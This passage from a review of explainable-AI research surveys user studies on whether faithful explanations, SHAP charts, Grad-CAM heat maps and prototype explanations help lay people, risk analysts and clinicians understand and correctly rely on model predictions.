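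People's own ratings did not reliably show who understood the AI. With perfect explanations, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how it worked. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, 40 and 37 per cent still agreed, although hardly anyone in those groups could predict it. Ratings and accuracy correlated modestly in the group with perfect explanations, at 0.28 to 0.43 depending on the question, and mostly did not correlate in the other groups. Within the group with perfect explanations, the correlation appeared only among the high scorers, but splitting 51 people in two leaves small samples.

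Ratings are only weakly linked to understanding, which limits what researchers can learn by comparing them with computed scores. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 lay people rate 85 counterfactual explanations and computed seven standard scores for each explanation. Only one score correlated noticeably with overall ratings, at 0.31. For predictions about poisonous mushrooms, people preferred explanations that changed few features, while for predictions about obesity they preferred ones that covered more of the features with large SHAP values. The samples were only big enough to detect strong relationships.

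Raters can even mark an explanation down for being faithful. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 20 explanation methods for image classifiers. One question was whether the explanation matched how the rater would explain the image. A faithful heat map of the husky model would score badly on that question. They propose reporting predicted human ratings and faithfulness scores as separate measures.

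### An audit with risk analysts

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested computed scores in much more realistic conditions. Their 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on card fraud, two kinds of loan, income and risks in pregnancy. The screen showed the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high", and the case data. Participants marked each case as risk or no risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

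All the explanations had the same layout. They used eight variants of the Shapley value, which differed only in how they filled in absent features. Some cases had no explanation and served as a control. Participants did not know which variant they were seeing. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between people, datasets and models, and for the difficulty of each case.

The results are odds ratios with their standard errors. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and an estimate within about two standard errors of 1 could easily be due to chance. Accuracy and confidence are compared with having no explanation. Clarity can't be rated without an explanation, so it is compared with the average explanation instead.

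| Variant | Source of values for absent features | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 1.20 ± 0.15 |
| Mean baseline | Average values | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.17 ± 0.14 | 1.49 ± 0.19 |
| Uniform | Random values from each feature's range | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 0.79 ± 0.09 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
| Marginal | Random cases from the data | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 |
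| Joint-marginal | A separate random case for each feature | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.52 ± 0.19 | 1.20 ± 0.16 |
| Conditional | Cases that resemble this one | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.23 ± 0.14 | 1.58 ± 0.20 |
| Counterfactual | Altered versions of the case with a different output | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 1.25 ± 0.16 | 1.55 ± 0.20 |
| Filtered conditional | Cases whose output falls in a chosen range | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 1.30 ± 0.16 |

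The audit found no reliable improvement from any variant, but it was too small to rule out a useful improvement. The joint-marginal variant had the highest odds ratio for accuracy, 1.19. If people decide 80 of 100 cases correctly without an explanation, that ratio would raise the number to about 83, with an uncertainty range of roughly 76 to 87.

The effects on confidence were easier to detect. If half of all decisions made without an explanation were rated "strong", an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to about 61 per cent. The conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline variants had the largest effects, and every estimate was above 1. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, a tendency to defer to the machine, because confidence rose but accuracy did not. They did not count how often people followed a wrong score, so over-reliance is plausible but was not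 shown directly.

In the audit's faithfulness tests, the zero baseline did best on deletion and the filtered conditional variant did best on insertion, yet people found these two the most confusing of the eight. The zero baseline also lengthened the typical review by 16 per cent. Its deletion score may partly reflect the test itself, which, as Colin and colleagues note, favours methods that fill in features the same way it does.

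The researchers also checked, case by case, whether computed scores predicted clarity and confidence. No score was positively associated with either. Sparser attributions were associated with lower confidence, but the interpretation of this result is limited because the screen always showed four bars. A sparser attribution made the chart more lopsided but did not give people less to read.

Case difficulty mattered far more than the choice of variant. The further the model's score was from the true outcome, the less likely people were to decide correctly (odds ratio 0.19), and explaining a misleading score did little to help. People were also less confident when the model was uncertain (odds ratio 0.44).

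The audit has several limitations. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and nearly half rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. An even split would have given each variant about 415 reviews, divided among five datasets and two models. All the reviews used the same interface.

The charts were also approximations. To make them fast enough for live use, the researchers trained a neural network to estimate each variant's attributions. Its top feature matched that of a slower, more exact calculation in 90 per cent of cases for the zero baseline, but in only 63 per cent for the conditional variant and 53 per cent for the counterfactual one. The last two variants raised confidence most, so people may have gained confidence from charts that often put the wrong feature first.

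### Necessary but not sufficient

Faithfulness made a large difference in the curve experiment and no detectable difference in the risk reviews, but the two studies measured different things. People in the curve experiment had to predict the model's behavior, while the analysts had to judge the case and never had to show that they understood the model. The eight Shapley variants also don't form a scale from less to more faithful, because each defines a feature's absence differently. The audit is therefore a better test of the scores than of faithfulness.

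The participants also differed in what they could consult besides the explanation. With the curves, the heat map was the only guide to the right region, and when it missed 30 per cent of that region, most people were close to guessing. Analysts could also use the score, the case data and their own experience. Their expertise might protect them from an unfaithful chart by helping them recognise a bar that makes no sense, or it might make them more vulnerable if a false bar fits what they already believe. The synthetic task removed expertise by design, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities, and five professionals are too few to do so.

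These results suggest that faithfulness can be necessary for understanding when people have no other way to find out what the model uses, but that it is not sufficient. Most people given a perfectly faithful explanation could not state a simple rule, and over half could not apply it reliably. Developers therefore have good reason to reject an explanation that is badly wrong about the model, but little reason to expect a small gain in a faithfulness score to help anyone.

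This is hard to turn into a minimum standard. An overlap of 85 per cent in the curve experiment does not correspond to any particular result on a deletion test, and Baer and colleagues say it is unclear where current methods would fall on their scale. Faithfulness may not even be a single quantity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that any two of three definitions of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently.

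The simulated AI was also always right, so a faithful heat map was accurate about both the curve and the AI's reasoning. Real models make mistakes, and a faithful explanation of a mistake shows the bad reason behind it. Baer and colleagues propose varying the AI's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness separately, which would show whether people who see a bad reason reject the advice or accept the reason.

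## How do professionals and lay people read feature attributions?

Whether people notice a bad reason in a bar chart of feature attributions depends on how they read the chart. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) recorded how people reason with such charts, turned the observed strategies into a computer model, and compared the model's answers with those of several hundred other people. The task was forward simulation, in which people predict the AI's output.

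### Strategies for reading the bars

The researchers, at the National University of Singapore, first asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud. Each case had five attributes, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity, and the students guessed which of two types the AI would assign it to. After each guess they saw the AI's answer. Each student worked with two of three displays. One had only the attribute values. Another added a feature importance chart, which showed how strongly each attribute supported the AI's prediction but not which type the attribute favoured. The third added a feature attribution chart, with red bars for one type and blue bars for the other.

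| Strategy | What the reader does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features | Picks a few attributes that seem to matter in general and recalls cases with similar values | Misses attributes that matter only in some cases, and makes no use of the chart |
| Salient features | Looks at the attributes with the longest bars in this case and recalls cases with similar values | Depends on memory of past cases |
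| Attribution sum | Adds up the bars for each type and picks the larger total | Without colours, the reader has to guess which type each bar favours |
| Importance categorisation | Looks for patterns in the lengths of the bars and ignores the attribute values | The same lengths can go with different values and different predictions |

With no chart, students relied on sensitive features. With the coloured bars, they all added up the two sides, often looking only at the longest bars unless the totals were close. With the importance chart, they used a mixture of the other strategies. One student decided that a wine was type 1 whenever "vinegar taint" had a longer bar than alcohol, whatever the wine contained. A few found the chart confusing and stopped using it.

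The computer model assumes that people classify a new case by recalling similar ones. Each remembered case gets the weight

S = exp(−αd − λ ln Δt)

where d is its difference from the new case on the attributes the reader attends to, Δt is the time since the reader saw it, α is the reader's sensitivity to differences, and λ is the rate of forgetting, which the researchers fixed at 0.5. Cases that have faded below a threshold drop out. The probability of answering "type 1" is the type 1 cases' share of the total weight.

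Suppose a reader with α = 10 remembers two wines. One was type 1, differed from the new wine by 0.1, and appeared 4 steps ago, so its weight is 0.18. The other was type 2, matched the new wine exactly, and appeared 16 steps ago, so its weight is 0.25. The model predicts that this reader will answer "type 2" 58 per cent of the time. For the attribution sum, the model instead adds the signed bars and converts the total into a probability. If the chart has no signs, the model first estimates each attribute's direction from remembered cases.

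The researchers then tested 335 people online, using data on wine, forests and personal income. Participants trained on ten cases with feedback, then predicted the AI's output for new cases with and without the chart. The table shows the percentage they got right.

| Training and test | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chart at any point | 68.4 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| Importance chart, visible in the test | 80.1 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
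| Importance chart, hidden in the test | 73.7 | 58.6 | 69.1 |
| Attribution chart, visible in the test | 85.8 | 94.7 | 83.8 |
| Attribution chart, hidden in the test | 79.7 | 56.6 | 66.7 |

On the forest data, people who could see the attribution chart predicted the model's output correctly almost 95 per cent of the time. Without it, they did no better than people who had never seen one. They had learned to add up the bars, which requires no knowledge of the model because the bars already contain its answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that training with either chart had a lasting benefit, but their pairwise tests show a clear advantage only for importance charts on the wine data, one of six comparisons. A forward-simulation test that leaves signed attributions on the screen may therefore measure little more than the ability to read them.

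The fitted model suggests that 22 to 35 per cent of people shown an importance chart ignored it and relied on a fixed set of attributes. Another 37 to 39 per cent worked out the missing directions and added up the bars, which was the most accurate way to use that chart. On the income data, the model's average accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with people's. It predicted individual answers better than three standard machine-learning methods, but for attribution charts a small neural network did better on a score that penalises extra parameters. The model can find only strategies that the researchers built into it, and those came from 20 students.

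The online results leave out the people who were worst at reading the charts. The researchers excluded another 165 participants, a third of those they recruited, for failing screening questions such as which two attributes had the longest bars.

### What clinicians prefer

Professionals' knowledge of the subject could help them question a chart. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten doctors in Pavia, Italy, real COVID-19 cases and predictions of whether each patient needed hospital or home care. Five doctors specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. All first watched a training video about the explanations.

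Every case came with three explanations. A SHAP chart listed the features by their contribution to a black-box model's prediction. AraucanaXAI explained the same model with a small decision tree, built from similar cases, that a doctor could follow as if-then rules. The third explanation was a Bayesian network, a separate, inherently interpretable model that links patient characteristics and outcomes by probabilities. The doctors rated from one to six how easily they understood each explanation and how much it helped them decide.

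SHAP scored highest on both questions and the Bayesian network lowest. Infectious disease specialists named SHAP as the most suitable method in 72 per cent of cases. Emergency doctors chose it in 44 per cent and AraucanaXAI in 36 per cent. Ratings of the Bayesian network also differed clearly by specialty, but ratings of the other two methods did not. Pairs of doctors who saw the same patients did not reach even moderate agreement in their ratings.

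Two of the doctors thought aloud as they worked. Both averaged 17 seconds on a SHAP chart, 20 to 30 seconds on the Bayesian network, and over 30 seconds on an AraucanaXAI tree. They often skipped the Bayesian network. The researchers treat time as a rough measure of mental effort, although talking aloud also takes time. The emergency doctor liked the trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency staff use. The infectious disease specialist missed having the patient in the room.

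The ten doctors each judged ten cases, which the researchers had chosen so that half the predictions were wrong. The doctors agreed with the prediction in 86 of the 100 judgements. Even if all 14 disagreements concerned wrong predictions, the doctors accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. The three who said they were familiar with AI agreed less often, in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, while the two sceptics agreed in 90 per cent.

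Bergomi and colleagues see this as a sign of over-reliance. The study cannot show that the explanations caused it, because there was no comparison condition with predictions alone and the doctors did not record a decision before seeing the prediction. The five correct predictions also came first, which may have built trust. Predictions counted as "wrong" if they differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of these patients were borderline, so doctors who agreed with the AI were not necessarily mistaken.

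Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, found a similar preference for SHAP among 15 cardiovascular staff in Germany, 12 of them cardiologists. The interviewees saw one patient's predicted risk of acute worsening of heart failure, explained by a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactual explanations, and a short rule based on two blood values. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. They liked the colours and the quick overview, and several preferred it to reading numbers.

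Clinicians could like the chart without knowing what it measured. "I don't know what a SHAP value is," one cardiologist said, and seven of the 15 interviewees were unsure at some point what the chart or its units meant. A brief explanation usually resolved the confusion. Haas and colleagues infer that clinicians need practical guidance more than technical detail. That is plausible, since doctors use many measurements they could not calculate themselves, but the interviews did not test whether anyone had read the chart correctly. Six interviewees misread the counterfactual table, mistaking three alternative scenarios for one patient's progress over time.

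A comparison published in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* separated the type of explanation from its presentation. Participants saw predictions about obesity or reoffending, explained by LIME attributions, if-then rules or counterfactual explanations, each shown as a diagram or as text. They then picked out the features that had influenced the prediction most. Participants who saw rules did best, while those who saw counterfactual explanations did about as well as those who saw only the prediction. Participants trusted diagrams more than text, so the preference for SHAP charts may be partly due to the bars themselves. The test of comprehension was narrow, though, because people could pass it by remembering which features the explanation had mentioned. It also put counterfactual explanations at a disadvantage, since they list what would have to change to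 get a different prediction, not what mattered most.

### Common misreadings

A reader can understand everything in a chart and still draw conclusions that it does not support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested this with 200 lay people and four types of explanation for predictions of disease risk. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be perfectly faithful. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to determine whether only one of them was true.

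One explanation was a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall. Participants judged two statements using the chart, and 68 per cent were right about the one it could settle. The other statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, so the right answer was "cannot infer", but fewer than 39 per cent chose it. Those who got this wrong were more confident than those who got it right. Participants may have answered partly from general knowledge about diabetes, and a single statement per explanation is a weak test. Still, the two types of explanation that people understood best, this chart and a plot of how two features changed the prediction, were also the ones they read too much into most often.

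Some readers mistake a feature's contribution to the model's output for a cause of the outcome. NT-proBNP, a substance that the heart releases under strain, had the longest bar in the heart-failure chart. A high value raises the model's output, but the strain itself endangers the patient. One cardiologist interviewed by Haas and colleagues called NT-proBNP "the key driver of decompensation risk" and expected the risk to fall if the value did. The cardiologist may have been speaking loosely. An internist in the same study objected that doctors cannot influence the value directly.

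From there, readers can easily start to treat the chart as advice on what to change. Another cardiologist said that the SHAP chart would inform medication doses and prompt checks for anaemia or iron deficiency. The checks are a reasonable way to follow up on a bar in the chart, but changing a dose because of one is riskier, since a SHAP value does not predict the effect of treatment. For example, a colleague looking at the counterfactual table warned that someone might order a transfusion just to raise the haemoglobin value.

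Readers also generalise from one case to others. In a lending experiment in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk of default by seven percentage points. A reader might conclude that the model always favours large families, but the figure applies only to that application.

Finally, readers can mistake a sensible-looking chart for evidence that the prediction is right. Ten of the 15 cardiovascular staff remarked that the SHAP chart matched their own clinical judgement, and nine thought they could learn something from it about the prediction's accuracy. A plausible chart is a much weaker reason for trust than an implausible one is for doubt, because a model can use the right blood values and still make the wrong prediction for the patient. The researchers had trained this model on only 173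 observations, many with missing data, and considered it unfit for clinical use, but the chart could not have shown this. The audit with fraud analysts and other reviewers points to the same danger, since explanations raised confidence without a detectable gain in accuracy.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes preventing such errors by pairing each explanation with a second one that corrects the likely misreading of the first.

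### The illusion of understanding

Kaur and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Chromik and colleagues, observed that even data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts of interpretability tools at face value. They often failed to use the charts to find faults in the data or the model, which was the purpose of the tools.

People believe they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it, and then they rate their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil named this related bias the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues later looked for it in 40 people guided by a moderator over video call and 107 who worked alone online. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded red or blue according to its Shapley value. They could load more requests or invent an applicant and see the model's prediction. At each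 stage they rated their understanding of the model from one to seven, where four meant knowing which features mattered more than others.

| Stage | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
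| After seeing their own test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On the eight-question test, people with a moderator got 2.85 right on average and people online got 2.66. Guessing would have yielded 1.86, so both groups had learned something, but far less than their ratings implied.

The fall in the last row is weak evidence for the illusion, because people who have just seen a poor result are likely to rate themselves lower. The earlier fall in the moderated group is stronger evidence, because these people lowered their ratings after trying to explain the model but before anyone had told them they were wrong. The online group spent less time on the same task and showed no clear fall at that point, so the effect may depend on how seriously people try to explain the model.

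Shapley values also account for only part of the overestimate. The online group rated its understanding at 4.33 after seeing only the predictions, and the explanations raised that rating by 0.42. By the end, the group's average rating was lower than before it had seen any explanation.

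## Do heat maps help clinicians who read medical images?

When a model reads a chest X-ray, its features are pixels, and a bar chart of their attributions would have a quarter of a million bars, too many for a doctor to use. Software instead shows the attributions as a heat map over the image. A red patch over the lower left lung encourages the same inference as the cardiologists' SHAP chart, that the model relied on sensible evidence and so is probably right.

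### How a program draws a heat map

The simplest heat maps use gradients. For each pixel, the program calculates how much the model's output, such as its score for pneumonia, would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The size of this gradient sets the pixel's colour on the map. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all pixels, so the method is fast.

*Explainability of deep neural networks for MRI analysis of brain tumors* notes that plain gradient maps are noisy and suffer from saturation. When a model is already almost certain, changing one pixel slightly barely moves the score, so a region that determined the decision can have gradients near zero. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps from several copies of the image, each with random speckle added.

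Grad-CAM, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, starts from one of the network's last layers instead of the pixels. By that stage the network has condensed the image into a coarse grid, often about 7 by 7 cells, and it holds many versions of this grid, known as channels. Each channel responds to some pattern, and its activation is high in the cells where that pattern appears. Write A(k, p) for the activation of channel k in cell p, y for the model's score and N for the number of cells. The program first gives each channel a weight by averaging the gradients over all its cells:

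w(k) = (1/N) × Σ ∂y/∂A(k, p)

It then adds up the weighted channels in each cell and keeps only the positive part:

heat(p) = max(0, Σ w(k) × A(k, p))

The first sum runs over cells and the second over channels. Finally, the program stretches the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose three channels matter for a pneumonia score. The first responds to hazy tissue (weight 0.6), the second to sharp edges (weight −0.2), and the third to plastic tubes (weight 0.8). In a cell over the lower left lung, their activations are 3, 1 and 0, so the heat is 1.6. Over a rib, they are 0.5, 4 and 0, which gives −0.5, and the program sets this to zero. Near the collarbone, where a hospital tube appears in the image, they are 0, 0 and 2, which gives 1.6 again.

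The doctor sees two equally red patches, one over a sign of pneumonia and the other over a tube, which may go with pneumonia only because sicker patients tend to have tubes. The calculation had a separate contribution from each of the three channels, but adding them together discarded the difference between the patches. A heat map can therefore show where the model responded but not what it responded to. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to such maps in general. Grad-CAM's last step also hides any region that counted against the diagnosis.

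Some heat maps hardly depend on the model. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed "sanity checks", one of which replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and redraws the map. The randomised network has learned nothing, so a map that explains the model should look different. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sends only positive signals back through the network, produced much the same map either way, because it mostly traces edges in the image. In 2023 Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative maps can easily score well on this test, so a map that passes may still be a poor explanation of the model.

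### High ratings and small effects

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of image-reading models. Attribution methods appeared in 37 of them (72.5 per cent), including Grad-CAM in 20. About two-thirds of the studies (33) had ten or fewer evaluators.

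Clinicians mostly liked the explanations. Across all types of explanation, 25 of the 33 studies that measured understandability reported a positive effect, as did 24 of the 33 that measured trust. In one exception, ten radiologists rated heat maps of prostate scans poorly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including wrong predictions, and two of those had positive results.

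The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing a positive effect on diagnosis, but that figure overstates the benefit of the explanations. In one of the 23, a study of neurosurgeons, nearly all the improvement came from the AI's prediction, and the heat map added no detectable gain.

Ud Din and colleagues judged eight studies to have a low risk of bias. Two of these asked 97 clinicians and 31 geneticists, respectively, for their opinions of heat maps, which were favourable. The three that measured the maps' effect on diagnoses found no benefit. The neurosurgeons' accuracy hardly changed. In a study of breast cancer, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the system added maps of the tumour's location to its advice. In the third study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps for COVID-19 X-rays during real shifts, but did not change their diagnoses. This result is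 weak evidence about heat maps in particular, since the predictions made no difference either. Another study in live clinical settings, on narrowed neck arteries, reported a significant improvement across three centres.

The review concludes that explanations built from examples look more promising than heat maps. Its strongest evidence is an experiment in which counterfactual images, altered to change the model's diagnosis, scored higher than heat maps on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the 118 participants were not medical experts, so the result may not apply to clinicians who read scans.

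### Separating the heat map from the prediction

A few studies report much larger gains. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 912 images twice, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, equivalent to a drop from 30 errors to one, and reading time fell by about a quarter.

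The radiologists had already seen the images once, so memory and practice could have made them faster and more accurate even without the maps. The second reading was also the first to include any output from the model, which was right on more than 99 per cent of its test images. A bright patch over a nodule can reveal that the model has found something, and nobody read the images with the prediction alone, so the study can't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of knowing the prediction. The 912 images also came from only about 24 patients, since each patient contributed 38.

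Three other studies did include AI-only support. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image.

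| Study | Readers | Measure | Unaided | AI-only support | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 35 | Correct answers | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Djoumessi and colleagues | 6 | Correct answers | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

In all three, the prediction brought a clear improvement, and the explanation brought a further one that was too small to distinguish from chance.

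Of the three, only the neurosurgeons saw a standard post-hoc heat map. All 35 worked in Canada, and 21 were residents. Each read up to 25 MRI scans and decided whether the tumour in each was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. They gave an answer, could revise it after seeing the AI's prediction, and could revise it again after seeing a SmoothGrad map. Jin and colleagues had picked SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it scored best for faithfulness.

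The prediction changed 44 of 759 decisions, 36 of them for the better. The heat map changed 13, nine for the better and four for the worse. Ud Din and colleagues correctly report that 31 per cent of the changes prompted by explanations were wrong, but that percentage represents only those four decisions.

The AI was wrong on three of the 25 scans, and an explanation could help most in these cases. Of the 89 decisions on these scans, the neurosurgeons got 50 right on their own, 42 after seeing the AI's wrong prediction, and 43 after also seeing the heat map. Jin and colleagues think the maps failed because they gave no reasons and described no clinical features that could help a doctor recognise a mistake.

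The design may have put the heat map at a disadvantage, because the neurosurgeons had already committed themselves twice before they saw it. They were also asked for each scan whether they wanted to check the explanation, and 23 of the 35 said yes less than 30 per cent of the time. They were more likely to want it when they disagreed with the AI.

### Heat maps and faulty models

Regulators have hoped that explanations would let clinicians spot a bad model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, for signs of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw model predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Some predictions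 came from models built to be systematically biased.

Healthcare Dive reports that an ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over their unaided baseline, and by 4.4 points when it came with explanations. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations recovered 2.3 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance, and still left clinicians about nine points below their baseline. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. A clinician who sees a red patch in an irrelevant part of the image may take it as a hint to look there rather than as evidence against the model.

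A 2023 pilot study of 92 radiologists who read mammograms supports the same conclusion. Over 2,760 decisions, neither heat maps nor heat maps with added numerical details reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues excluded the study from their main analysis because its researchers had designed the explanations by hand. That is partly a strength here, because flaws in a particular heat-map algorithm cannot explain the result.

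Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a model that did well in the laboratory but badly on images from a hospital. It was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each received three examinations at random. They decided whether each image showed an abnormality such as a fracture, then saw a Grad-CAM map and decided again. They learned the AI's diagnosis and how certain it was only after this second decision.

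Showing the heat map before the AI's diagnosis isolates the map's effect. Across all images, accuracy barely changed, from 52.2 per cent before the map to 52.8 per cent after it. With students and qualified radiographers weighted equally, accuracy on examinations with a real abnormality fell from 66 to 58 per cent after the map, then rose to 72 per cent once participants saw the AI's diagnosis. Pooling all participants gives a smaller fall, from 63 to 59 per cent. Most of the fall was among students, who dropped from 63 to 51 per cent, compared with 68 to 65 per cent for qualified radiographers. Students also said more often that the map had changed their mind (23.5 per cent of the time, against 14.3 per cent).

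One explanation is that people who had already spotted a fracture changed their minds when the map highlighted the wrong bone or very little. Rainey and colleagues did not test this directly. People who are unsure are also easier to sway, and these participants were close to guessing from the start, perhaps because 40 of the 94 did the task on a mobile phone.

### Boxes around small lesions

The best case for marking regions comes from ophthalmology. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, and in the mild stage the only signs may be a few tiny bulges or spots of blood, which even experienced doctors overlook.

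Djoumessi and colleagues used an inherently interpretable model. It cuts a photograph of the retina into overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels, scores each patch separately for evidence of disease, and averages the scores to reach its decision. During training, a penalty pushes most of the patch scores towards zero. The map of scores is therefore a step in the model's calculation. On photographs in which eye doctors had marked the lesions, 94 per cent of the regions that this model highlighted contained a lesion, compared with 66 per cent for guided backpropagation applied to a standard network. As with the husky model, this overlap does not measure faithfulness.

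Six ophthalmologists with 4 to 17 years of experience did three tasks of 60 photographs each: one unaided, one with the model's prediction and certainty, and one with both of these plus up to 12 boxes around the most suspicious patches. A third of the photographs showed healthy eyes, a third mild disease and a third moderate disease. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was wrong on a quarter of them.

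The doctors took 11.7 seconds per photograph with the boxes, compared with 15.9 seconds with the prediction alone and 15.2 seconds unaided. The time saved over the prediction alone was statistically significant. For mild disease, accuracy was 48 per cent unaided, 62 per cent with the prediction and 73 per cent with the boxes. Only the difference between the boxes and no AI was statistically significant, so the gain from 62 to 73 per cent could be due to chance. The researchers found no loss of accuracy when the model was wrong, but they checked this on only 15 photographs per task.

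The study had only six readers, and three of them co-wrote it and had also marked lesions on images from the same collection. The researchers don't report varying the order of the tasks, so practice may account for some of the speed. Their statistical model also treated the 360 decisions in each task as independent, although the same six people made them all, which can make results look more certain than they are.

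Still, a benefit is more plausible here than it was for the brain tumours. A neurosurgeon can see the tumour without help and has to judge what kind it is, so a map showing its location adds little. An ophthalmologist looking for one small bulge in a whole retina mainly needs to know where to look, and can recognise the bulge once a box marks it.

### Matching images to examples

Some other explanations describe the pattern in words, as concept-based explanations for dermatologists do. Nicolson and colleagues instead used visual prototypes, which are small parts of training images that the model keeps for comparison. For a new ultrasound image, the model measures how closely each region resembles each prototype, multiplies the similarities by learned weights, and adds them up into a score for each of 13 age ranges. The explanation is based on the same comparisons, for example that one part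 of the head looks like part of a head from a 30-week pregnancy.

The original model had 65 prototypes, too many for anyone to look through. After the researchers removed the model's weak connections and retrained it, four prototypes accounted for an average of 80 per cent of the reasoning, up from 42 per cent. Clinicians saw these prototypes as heat maps alongside the matching training images.

The ten clinicians each read 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart: unaided, with the model's estimate, and with the estimate and its prototypes. They normally measure the fetus and look up its age on a growth chart, so judging age by eye was unfamiliar. The model's average error was 9.4 days, well below theirs at every stage.

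The small average gain from the explanations, 1.4 days, hides a split. Six people became more accurate and four less.

| Clinician | Change in error after adding explanations (days) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 |
| 1 | −7.1 |
| 2 | −5.9 |
| 3 | −2.8 |
| 4 | −1.1 |
| 5 | −0.2 |
| 6 | +0.4 |
| 7 | +1.2 |
| 8 | +4.4 |
| 9 | +4.6 |

The small shifts for Clinicians 4 and 6 cannot reflect a change in how far they followed the model, because both stayed within its age range on every image in both stages. The largest changes are harder to dismiss. Clinician 0 agreed with the model on 49 per cent of images before seeing explanations and 98 per cent afterwards, and said that seeing where the model looked had improved "trust and understanding". Clinician 8's agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent, and this clinician reported losing interest in the algorithm and no longer revealing its predictions.

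Both results may reflect persuasion more than understanding. The model was much better at the task than the clinicians, so anyone the prototypes persuaded to follow it would improve, even if they learned nothing about how it worked. If the model had been worse than the clinicians, persuading them to follow it would have done harm.

The matches were often hard to follow. One clinician complained that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, in images taken from a different position, and that some were in areas too blurred to analyse by eye. A prototype shows two regions that the model treats as similar, but not how they are similar, and a clinician used to measuring heads may see no resemblance.

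Nicolson and colleagues found that age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict which clinicians would benefit from the explanations. The only link was that clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be the ones whose estimates had improved (a correlation of 0.74). This fits poorly with the curve experiment, where people's ratings of their own understanding were unreliable, and it needs repeating because the study had only ten clinicians. Even if the link holds, a hospital would find out who was worse off with the explanations only after they had used them.

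## Are explanations in terms of human concepts easier to use?

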